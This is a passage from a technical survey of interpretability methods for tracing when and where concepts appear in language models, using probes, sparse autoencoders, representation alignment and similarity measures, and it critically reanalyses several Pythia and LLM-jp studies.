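Another weakness of the reasoning probe is that it may partly detect how the questions are phrased. One feature, which fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", contributed to the probe's score on 71 of the multi-step questions and none of the single-fact ones.

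Palit and colleagues also traced which features contributed to the probes at each layer. In one example prompt per concept, the features for neighboring layers overlapped little at first, but the overlap reached about 90% between layers 8 and 12. This suggests that much of the computation is in place well before toxicity's steepest rise. However, part of the increase arises because a probe can draw on features from all earlier layers, so adding one layer changes the set less at layer 10 than at layer 2.

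### Hierarchies and context

Sakata and colleagues searched each model for the layers at which their linear maps between children, such as "Osaka", and parents, such as "Japan", worked best.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer for the child | Layer for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 20 | 27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 25 | 28 |

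The best layers for the child lie between 38% and 63% of the way through the model. The search optimized the average of how often the map picked the right parent and how often changing the activation made the model rank a different parent higher, so these may not be the layers where the hierarchy is most readable.

Scores also depend on the method used to read the activations. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the linear maps picked the right parent 68% of the time and an ordinary linear classifier 55%, even though the classifier was trained on some of the test data. A low score at a layer can therefore result from a poor choice of method.

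Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually compare them by relative depth. Hu and colleagues provide some support for this. They scored how similarly two models arrange the same concepts, where 1 means the arrangements are identical except for rotation and scale. At matching relative depths, the score stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers.

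They also found that the effect of context changes with depth. A quarter of the way through four models, changing the prompt moved concrete words slightly less than abstract ones, with rank correlations between −0.07 and −0.13. Three quarters of the way through, it moved concrete words slightly more, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.22. These effects are small, but a layer profile measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

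### Matching latents between layers

Researchers have to choose a probe's categories in advance. To follow other features through a model, they can train an SAE at each layer and match latents between neighboring layers, as they do between checkpoints.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched latents in GPT-2 small by how similarly they fired on 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a latent in the next layer. A latent for panic and anxiety passed through from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of all latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

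This probably overstates the turnover in the model. The cutoff is strict, and even two SAEs trained on the same layer can share fewer than half their latents. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were in the part of the activation that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features split or merged. But they checked only along each feature's old direction, so they would have missed a feature that had rotated.

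Some new latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia in layer 2 fired almost only when two latents in layer 1 also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names. A latent for "evidence" in any context was followed two layers later by one for evidence in court. These cases suggest that categories can become narrower in later layers, but the links between latents are based on correlations, which only weakly predicted the effect of removing the earlier latent.

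Balagansky and colleagues instead matched latents in Gemma-2-2B by their weights, which requires no text. Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold θ below which it stays off. The researchers divided each latent's encoder weights by θ and multiplied its decoder vector by θ, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives every latent a threshold of 1. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 5 and a decoder vector of length 1, the adjusted vector has length 5. Because thresholds grow along with the activations, the adjusted vectors reflect each layer's scale. Balagansky and colleagues then found the one-to-one pairing with the smallest squared differences between weights.

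A language model judged whether matched latents had labels with the same meaning. Almost none did in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. From there, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. The early failures may come from the SAEs, which averaged between 59 and 141 active latents per token in the first five layers and between 68 and 83 in the next twenty. Matches improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar averages.

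They also tested persistence by skipping a layer and using the matched latents to predict its output. Beyond layer 10, this only slightly worsened the model's predictions. But reusing the previous layer's reconstruction eventually worked about as well, so the test mainly shows that the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next.

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) found similar continuity in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained one SAE on each group of similar neighboring layers, except for the last layer, which needed its own. This cut training computation by up to half with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality, which implies that many directions remain usable across several layers.

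Matching by direction is less suitable for finding where a model builds a new feature. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) examined how latents from layer 7 of Pythia-160M combine with the output of layer 8's feed-forward block. They removed one latent's contribution to that output and measured the change in a latent after layer 8. The change was at least two standard deviations in 38,125 combinations. In 88% of these, neither the layer 7 latent nor the removed one had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the affected latent. The share was 54% in a partial test on Gemma 3 4B.

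*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, so they don't have to be matched across layers afterwards. Training starts at the output and works backwards, which favors features that affect the model's predictions. A category that is readable but has little effect on the output could therefore be missing from the dictionary.

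## Comparing models of different sizes

Checkpoints of one model all have activation vectors of the same length, but models of different sizes usually don't. A token's vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. A probe for place names in Pythia-70M has 512 weights, so it can't score a vector from either of the larger models. Equal lengths wouldn't solve the problem, because each model learns its own directions. "Place name" may lie along the third axis in one model and along a mixture of hundreds of axes in another.

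Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting a new probe or dictionary to each model and comparing only the scores. Alternatively, they can fit a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

### A new probe for each size

Wang and colleagues fitted separate probes to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, so they could compare selectivity and timing, measures that each have the same meaning in both models. This design is the simplest and usually the safest, but it cannot show whether the two models arrange a category in the same way.

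A probe on a wider model has more weights, so it can memorize more labels. Researchers therefore need to run a control probe for every model size and train all the probes on the same number of examples.

### Rotating one space onto another

The standard way to map one space onto another is orthogonal Procrustes. Researchers run the same texts through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and stack the results into two matrices, X and Y, so that each row holds the same token in both. For spaces with the same number of dimensions, the method finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that brings X as close as possible to Y:

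R = argmin ‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

Requiring R to be orthogonal keeps every length and angle unchanged. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives the solution using a singular value decomposition. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

Suppose two toy models represent four words as follows.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| oak | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
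| red | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| blue | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Here XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and R is a quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates "dog" from "oak" in model A, with scores of 2 and −2. In model B the same weights give both words a score of 0. The rotated weights, (1, 0)R = (0, 1), give the words the same scores in model B as they had in model A, 2 and −2.

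A rotation can align two models' representation spaces only if they have the same number of dimensions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) keeps the same number of high-variance directions from each model and rotates those. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) instead uses a rectangular matrix that places the smaller space inside the larger one without changing lengths or angles. Both methods leave out some of the larger model's directions, so they could miss a category that only the larger model represents.

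An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) works between spaces of different widths and can stretch some directions more than others, but this flexibility can make it worse at matching counterparts. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped between models that were each trained on a single language. A rotation found the right counterpart in the other language 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a map. Affine maps had a lower average error than the rotation (0.439 against 0.689) but found the right counterpart less often.

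A map can also work for one direction and fail for much of the rest. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning and used affine maps to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models. It had the same effect at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. But when the small model's tools were used to describe and rebuild whole activations from the 8B and 30B models, they recovered only 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% in the small model itself. A successful transfer of "place name" would therefore be weak evidence that other categories transfer too.

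### Checking whether two spaces match

Before trusting a rotation, researchers can check whether the two models arrange the same texts similarly. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For centered activations it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to comparing two tables that hold the dot products between every pair of texts, one table per model. Both tables have one row and one column per text, so the models' widths don't have to match. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale.

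CKA indicates whether a good rotation between the two spaces exists. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error once the spaces have the same scale. But rotating either space leaves CKA unchanged, so it can't be used to check whether a particular rotation is correct. That requires testing the rotation on texts not used to fit it.

Cosine-matrix correlation is a similar check. It computes the cosine between every pair of vectors in each of two models, then correlates the two lists. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared 21 emotions in 12 models this way, using 210 cosines per model.

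The two checks can disagree sharply. Suppose model C places "dog" and "oak" at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and "red" and "blue" at (0, 3) and (0, −3). All its cosines equal those in model A, so the correlation is 1. But CKA is only 0.35, because model A spreads the words mainly along the first axis and model C along the second. A probe can still read the same categories from both models.

Similarity scores can also be high when one model lacks a category that the other represents. Suppose one model places four texts at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and another keeps the first number but replaces the second with zero. If the sign of the second number marks legal text, a probe can read the category perfectly in the first model and not at all in the second. Yet CKA and the cosine correlation are both above 0.999. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*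 (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear readouts for many possible tasks. This average can be high even if the readout for one category fails.

CKA can also give wider models higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. For 1,000 texts and purely random activations, the expected score is about 0.38 between a 512-dimensional model and a 768-dimensional one, and about 0.73 between a 2,048-dimensional model and a 4,096-dimensional one. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses a version of CKA that corrects for this inflation.

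Different similarity measures also give different results on real models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by when they fired, then compared how their decoder directions were arranged. For one pair of middle layers, a measure that searches for correlated directions gave 0.70, while a correlation of pairwise distances gave only 0.195. Random pairings scored below 0.01 on both, so the models share some structure, but whether it counts as strong depends on the measure. Before computing these scores, the researchers discarded most pairs, typically about 80%, including any whose top tokens had no word in common.

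### How a cutoff creates a jump

Comparisons between model sizes often count the categories present in each model, which requires a cutoff, such as probe accuracy above 90%. If a probe's accuracy is 88% for every category in a small model and 92% in a larger one, the share of categories counted as present rises from 0% to 100%, although accuracy improved by only four percentage points.

The size of the jump depends on how tightly the categories cluster around the cutoff. If their accuracies were spread evenly between 70% and 95%, the same four-point gain would raise the share from 20% to 36%. Reporting the average accuracy and the share at several cutoffs shows this difference. Accuracy itself involves a cutoff, since each example counts as either right or wrong, so it also helps to report the probability the probe assigns to the correct label.

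The same issue is central to a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), they added that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method causes many of these jumps. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their finding that smoother measures, such as the loss, improve predictably with size on the same tasks.

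*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behavior but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs. It remains unclear which jumps correspond to real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

Chance differences between training runs may also cause a sudden jump in performance between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer problems than they had seen. At many sizes, some random seeds produced models that did well and others models that did badly, with few in between. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly or suddenly with size. Most comparisons of Pythia sizes use one training run per size, so they cannot rule out the seed as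 the cause of a jump.

### What changes as models grow

Early evidence on how model size affects features came from individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons from a feed-forward layer, and reduced k from 256 to 1. If a probe still works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to identify the feature.

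On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the pattern varied. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as size increased. Parts of speech and compound words changed little, and for some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can learn rarer features that reduce the loss less, and can split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A single-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model even though that model had learned more.

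These results concern how models distribute a feature among neurons, and a category spread over many neurons may still be linearly readable. A good single neuron is also easier to find in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, than in the smallest, which has about 12,000. Individual neurons mattered less in the large model. Switching off one French-language neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

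*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) looked at a more abstract category, true statements, in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It plotted activations for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" along the directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false for both kinds. These plots show only the strongest patterns, so the 7B model might have a shared truth direction that is too weak to see.

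Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on one topic worked better on other topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then shifted activations along the directions of probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, to make the model label false statements as true.

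| Method for finding the direction | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Difference between the averages of true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Truth seems to matter much more in the larger model when the probe is logistic regression, but the effect is about the same in both models when the probe is the difference in averages. A trend with size may therefore reflect how well the probe suits each model.

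The broadest recent study is Li and Kim's *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which tested 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model's probe was the difference between its average final-layer activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which came from linguistics papers and a textbook. Li and Kim tested the probes on 67 sets of sentences from the BLiMP benchmark, each about a different grammatical rule or construction. A probe succeeded on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points.

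The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in Pythia-14M and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy also rose with model size, so the trend is not an artifact of the cutoff used to define success. The probe succeeded on at least 27 sets in every model other than Pythia-14M, which suggests that even quite small models have a general direction for grammaticality, and that it applies to more constructions in larger models.

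For each pair of sentences, Li and Kim also checked whether the probe scored the grammatical one higher and whether the model gave it a higher probability. In small models, the probe did worse than the model's probabilities, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap closed as size increased, and in some larger models the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points. Small models therefore encode more grammatical information than this probe detects. Some of the information that the probe finds only in larger models may also be present in smaller ones, but in a less linear form or in a layer that Li and Kim did not probe.

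However, these models differ in more than size. The smallest come from the Pythia family and the largest from Qwen3, which is much newer and was trained on different data. A comparison within Pythia avoids this problem, but its result still depends on the checkpoint. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measured how much of the variation in six Pythia models' representations lies between categories of words. The share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. Comparing only the final checkpoints would show that the sizes differ, but not that all six followed the same path for much of training.

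### Frequency as a rival explanation

A larger model may represent a category better because it has seen more examples of it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested this idea with factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, Merullo, Smith and colleagues fitted an affine map from the activation for the subject ("France") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model switched to the intended new answer. A high rate means a linear map captures how the model uses the relation.

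Across eight checkpoints of two OLMo models, a relation's score tended to be higher the more often its subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text (correlation 0.82). The correlations were weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough, whether that happened early or late in training.

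| Model | Co-occurrences needed for an average score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Frequency and size therefore seem to work together. A relation whose pairs appear together 2,500 times would probably be linear in OLMo-7B but not in OLMo-1B, so its linearity would appear to emerge with size. One with 10,000 co-occurrences would be linear in both. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.9 is another cutoff. Applying these results to categories also assumes that categories behave like relations.

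The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so how often a category appears in that text can't fully explain the differences between them, though it could explain which categories the smaller models lack. Across families, frequency could explain much more, since newer models have often been trained on many times as much text. To separate the effects of frequency and model size, researchers could compare equally frequent categories across sizes, or follow one model as its exposure to a category grows.

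A model can also know rare facts without representing them linearly. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for this relation scored 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

A model's representation of truth may depend less directly on exposure. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn truth the same way, those that have memorized more facts have more examples from which to learn such a direction.

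A concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary recovers it, as well as whether a model learns it. Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that wider dictionaries trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet recovered rarer concepts. If researchers train a wider dictionary on a larger model, they may therefore find rare categories that an equally wide dictionary would also have found in the smaller model.

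## Two studies that varied training time, depth and model size together

Most experiments on emergence vary only one of checkpoint, layer and model size, but two studies from 2025 varied all three. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, in *The Birth of Knowledge*, applied a single dictionary to everything they compared and found abrupt jumps. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, trained a new dictionary for each checkpoint, layer and size, and found that language models learn English and Japanese categories separately before merging some of them. In both studies, the choice of dictionary affects what the reported numbers mean.

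### Exam subjects in one fixed dictionary

Sawmya and colleagues used 26,074 multiple-choice questions from two exam benchmarks, on subjects such as physics, economics, history and ethics. They joined each question and its candidate answers into one text, left out the letter of the correct answer, and ran the text through Pythia models. They kept only the activation at the final token of each text. To follow training, they used 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Nine are from the first 1,000 steps and one is from step 5,000. The rest are 10,000 steps apart, except for the last, at step 143,000.

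They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the last checkpoint of the 12B model and let exactly one latent fire on each text. They then counted what share of the labeled concepts were active at other checkpoints, in other layers and in smaller models. There are three main results:

- Fewer than 3% of concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The largest rise, 55.9 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000, after a dip of 31.8 points. The timing varied from subject to subject.
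- Between the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the share of active concepts rose by 92.9 points.
- Some features that were active in early layers faded in the middle of the model and returned at the last layer.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that Pythia-12B acquired most of its exam subjects in a short stretch about a quarter of the way through training, and that a 160-million-parameter model has almost none of them.

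### What it takes for a concept to be active

When only one latent can fire on each text, a latent is active if it has the highest score on at least one question, so the number of active latents measures competition between latents. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for physics, one for history and one for everything else, with the following scores.

| Question | Physics latent | History latent | Third latent, early checkpoint | Third latent, later checkpoint |
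|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| History | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Economics | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

At the early checkpoint, the third latent has the highest score on every question, so only one of the three latents is active. At the later checkpoint, each latent has the highest score on one question, so all three are active. But the scores of the physics and history latents have not changed, and a cutoff of 3 on the physics latent's score picks out the physics question equally well at both checkpoints.

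A change in the average activation can produce this effect. A latent's score is a weighted sum of the activation, with weights w, so if the average shifts by a vector μ, the score shifts by w·μ on every text. The latent whose score rises most may then score highest on every text. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint can learn to correct for that checkpoint's average, but not for a different average at step 1,000. Wang and colleagues found that the average can strongly influence a linear readout. When they centered neither the activations nor the target values, even probes for random labels aligned with a direction related to the average activation. For three of their word statistics, these probes captured 33% to 57% more of the loss gradient than a random direction would on average.

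The count can also be too high. A physics latent that wins on a single history question counts as active, even though it has not detected any physics. With 26,074 questions and 512 latents, each latent would win on about 51 questions if the wins were evenly spread, so a threshold of one win is very low.

Allowing only one latent per text also works poorly for exam questions. A question about the ethics of medical research could belong to medicine, ethics or law, but only one latent can fire on it. The other subjects may be just as readable from the same activation, and a small change in the scores can change which latent fires.

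### The jump between steps 30,000 and 40,000

If the dip before the jump ended at step 30,000, the share of active concepts rose by only 55.9 − 31.8 = 24.1 points from before the dip to step 40,000. At least 31.8% of the concepts must have been active before the dip, since the share fell by 31.8 points and cannot go below zero. Many of the concepts that became active between steps 30,000 and 40,000 may therefore have been returning rather than appearing for the first time.

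A model can lose a category and learn it again, but shifting competition between latents would produce falls and rises like these even if the model's representations stayed the same. Experiments with shared dictionaries have shown that a dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint can also miss a category that was readable earlier along a different direction.

Most other studies of Pythia give much earlier dates.

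| Study | Model | What it followed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Probe for the number of the next verb | Steepest rise at step 297 |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Probe for part of speech | Steepest rise near step 490 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Choice of the correct verb form | From near chance to above 90% between about steps 64 and 2,000 |
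| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | Latents that later proved persistent | 73% and 59% present by step 1,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Most emergent crosscoder latents | Begin to form near step 1,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Context-sensitive latents | Mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia-12B | Concepts in exam questions | Largest rise between steps 30,000 and 40,000 |

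These dates do not directly contradict one another, because the models and concepts differ. Grammatical number can depend on a single word, whereas the subject of an exam question may depend on many, and the model has to carry that information to the final token. The closest comparison in the table is Ge's context-sensitive latents, which fire throughout particular kinds of passage. Those latents also form late, so a date of 30,000 to 40,000 steps for some subjects is plausible.

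The context-sensitive latents appeared over a tenfold range of training steps, so this comparison does not support a single jump. The topic of a text may also become readable early, as it did in the BERT models that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed.

Sawmya and colleagues also could not tell a steady rise from a sudden one, because they had no checkpoint between steps 30,000 and 40,000, a period in which the model reads about 20 billion tokens. Pythia has nine published checkpoints in that gap, so this question at least is easy to answer.

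### The jump between 160 and 410 million parameters

A rise of 92.9 points means that at most 7.1% of the concepts were active in Pythia-160M and at least 92.9% were active in Pythia-410M. No other comparison of these models shows a difference nearly as large. Stecher and colleagues found about 50 persistent latents in each of the two models, and Li and Kim found a usable direction for grammaticality in every Pythia model except the smallest. Neither study covered exam subjects, but their results make it unlikely that a model with 160 million parameters has almost no readable categories.

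Sawmya and colleagues used a Procrustes mapping to place the smaller models' activations in the 12B model's space before applying the dictionary. They checked the mapping by measuring the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and those of the 12B model. This similarity rises sharply at 410 million parameters, the size at which the concepts appear, so the increase in active concepts could be a result of better mapping.

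A poor match might reflect a real difference in how the 160M and 12B models arrange the questions, but a new probe might still recover the subjects from the 160M model's arrangement.

The difference in width probably doesn't explain the whole result. After a mapping that preserves lengths and angles, activations from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M fill at most 15% and 20%, respectively, of the 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B. Because these shares are similar, it makes more sense to examine how the mapping treats the average activation and a few very large coordinates. Because only one latent is allowed to fire, a systematic error in either could give the same latent the highest score on nearly every question.

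The random seed may also account for part of the gap. Researchers could check this by running the exam questions through the two additional Pythia-160M models that Ge and colleagues used.

### Features that fade and return

The return of early-layer features at the last layer is the most unusual of the three results, because a true return would require one layer to cancel a feature in the residual stream and a later layer to write it again. That is possible, but the feature may instead stay in the residual stream throughout, undetected by the dictionary in the middle layers.

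One possible cause of such a failure is massive activations, a few coordinates with values thousands of times larger than the typical one. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the largest value to the median in nine Pythia models throughout training. These extreme values are absent at step 0, but by the end of training the highest ratio is 83 in Pythia-14M, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. They are much larger in the middle layers, roughly where Sawmya's features fade, than in the first one to three layers and the last one or two, roughly where those features are visible.

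The pattern also appears outside Pythia. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the extreme values in LLaMA2-7B appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

Such a coordinate could hide a feature. Suppose its value is 1,000 in the middle layers and one latent's weight on it is 0.02. This adds 20 to that latent's score on every text. If the subject of a question changes the scores by only about 5, that latent scores highest every time and the subject latents look inactive. When the large value shrinks near the end of the model, the subject latents score highest again.

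This explanation is only an inference. Massive activations usually occur at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as periods and line breaks, but Sawmya and colleagues used the final token, so the explanation would apply mainly to questions whose last answer ends in a delimiter. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues took the largest value anywhere in each text, so their curves do not describe final tokens, and they averaged over only ten texts. One could test the explanation by removing the largest coordinates from the activations and counting the active concepts again.

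The contribution of the early layers is also uncertain. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M exist before training, and such features mainly respond to single tokens. In an early layer, the activation at the final token mostly reflects the end of the last answer option, because attention has brought in little of the rest of the question. A latent labeled "chemistry" might rank highest there because the last answer ends in "acid". Its activity at the last layer could have a different cause, such as which words the model predicts next. The same latent would then be active in both an early layer and the last layer even though the category had not returned.

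### Labels checked on ten texts

Sawmya and colleagues tested each label on five texts where the latent fired and five where it did not, and required an F1 score above 0.9. A label could pass with at most one false alarm and no misses. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. One false alarm and no misses gives 10/11, or 0.91, while one miss and no false alarms gives 8/9, or 0.89.

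If a judge flipped a coin for each text, the chance of passing would be 6 in 1,024. But the test can easily miss labels that are too broad. Suppose a label wrongly fits 5% of the texts on which its latent doesn't fire. If five of those texts are chosen at random, there is a 98% chance that the label wrongly fits at most one of them. Over the full collection, 5% is about 1,300 questions, while an average latent fires on about 51. The label "law" could therefore pass for a latent that fires on only a small fraction of the law questions.

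The labels are therefore reasonable evidence that each latent has a recognizable theme at the checkpoint where the researchers trained the SAE. They do not establish that the latent represents the whole subject, and they provide no evidence about what it responds to at other checkpoints, in other layers or in smaller models.

### The rerun that would decide

The most direct test would be to replace the fixed dictionary with a new linear probe for each subject, fitted at every checkpoint on the same questions and final-token activations. It should include the nine unused checkpoints between steps 30,000 and 40,000 and the usual controls: held-out questions, random labels and a classifier that uses only the words in each question.

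If accuracy for most subjects rises steeply between steps 30,000 and 40,000, the jump is real. If it rises near step 1,000 and then stays level, the jump comes from the dictionary. A gradual rise from step 1,000 to step 100,000 would fit Ge's context-sensitive latents and be evidence against a shared threshold.

The same design would settle the other two results. Probes trained separately on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M need no mapping between the models, and probes trained separately on each layer would show whether the subjects can still be decoded where the latents fade.

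A simpler experiment could isolate the effect of competition by keeping the original 512 latents, ignoring which one wins, and measuring how well each latent's score separates its own subject's questions from the rest. If this separation stays high while the number of winners jumps, competition explains the jump. If separation is low before step 30,000, the category may be missing or may lie along another direction, and only new probes or new dictionaries can distinguish these cases. The dictionaries could follow Stecher's design, with more training data and several seeds.

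### English and Japanese in separate dictionaries

Inaba and colleagues avoided the problem of a fixed dictionary by training a new SAE for every checkpoint, layer and size. They used five models from LLM-jp, a Japanese family of open models, with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The training text contained 1.7 trillion tokens, of which 950 billion were English and 592 billion Japanese.

Each SAE had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, half in each language. Inaba and colleagues used the first 64 tokens of each article, dropped the special token that marks the beginning, and scaled every activation to length 1. Dropping that token also removes one of the places where massive activations usually occur.

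They then compared how many English, Japanese and mixed latents the dictionaries contained. For each latent, they collected the tokens on which it fired at more than 70% of its maximum strength. They classed the latent as English if more than 90% of these tokens came from English text, as Japanese if more than 90% came from Japanese text, and as mixed otherwise.

A feature counts as mixed even if it fires on random tokens from both languages, so the researchers also measured whether the tokens that activate a feature have related meanings.

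### The monosemanticity score

Suppose a latent fires on "dog" 50% of the time, on "cat" 40% and on "hat" 10%. The token entropy measures how varied these words are. Inaba and colleagues calculate it with base-10 logarithms in their example:

H_token = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.41.

They then group words with similar meanings, using the input vectors of the 3.7B model and a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. "Dog" and "cat" form one group with a share of 0.9, and "hat" is alone with 0.1. The semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups:

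H_semantic = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.14.

The monosemanticity score is 1 − H_semantic/H_token, which gives 0.66 with unrounded entropies. The base of the logarithm cancels out. A latent that fires only on "dog" and "cat" scores 1 because both words belong to the same group, while a latent whose words each come from a different group scores 0.

A rare error can sharply lower the score of a latent that responds to a single word. By definition, a latent that fires only on "dog" scores 1, the best possible score. If it fires on "dog" 99% of the time and on "hat" 1%, the score falls to 0, the worst possible, because the two words are in separate groups and the two entropies are therefore equal. A low average score may mean that the latents fire on unrelated words, or that many of them respond to one word with occasional exceptions.

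The method has the advantage of using the same word groups for every checkpoint, layer and size, so a change in the score comes from a change in how the latents fire, not from a new definition of similarity.

### Three phases

In layer 14 of the 3.7B model, the dictionaries changed in three phases.

- Up to about 4 × 10⁸ tokens, most latents were mixed and had low scores. Two examples from the first training step, at 4 × 10⁶ tokens, scored 0.19 and 0.24 and fired on unrelated words in both languages.
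- Between 4 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁹ tokens, the share of mixed latents fell sharply and the scores rose. One latent fired on "give", "gave" and "given", and another on the Japanese names of countries.
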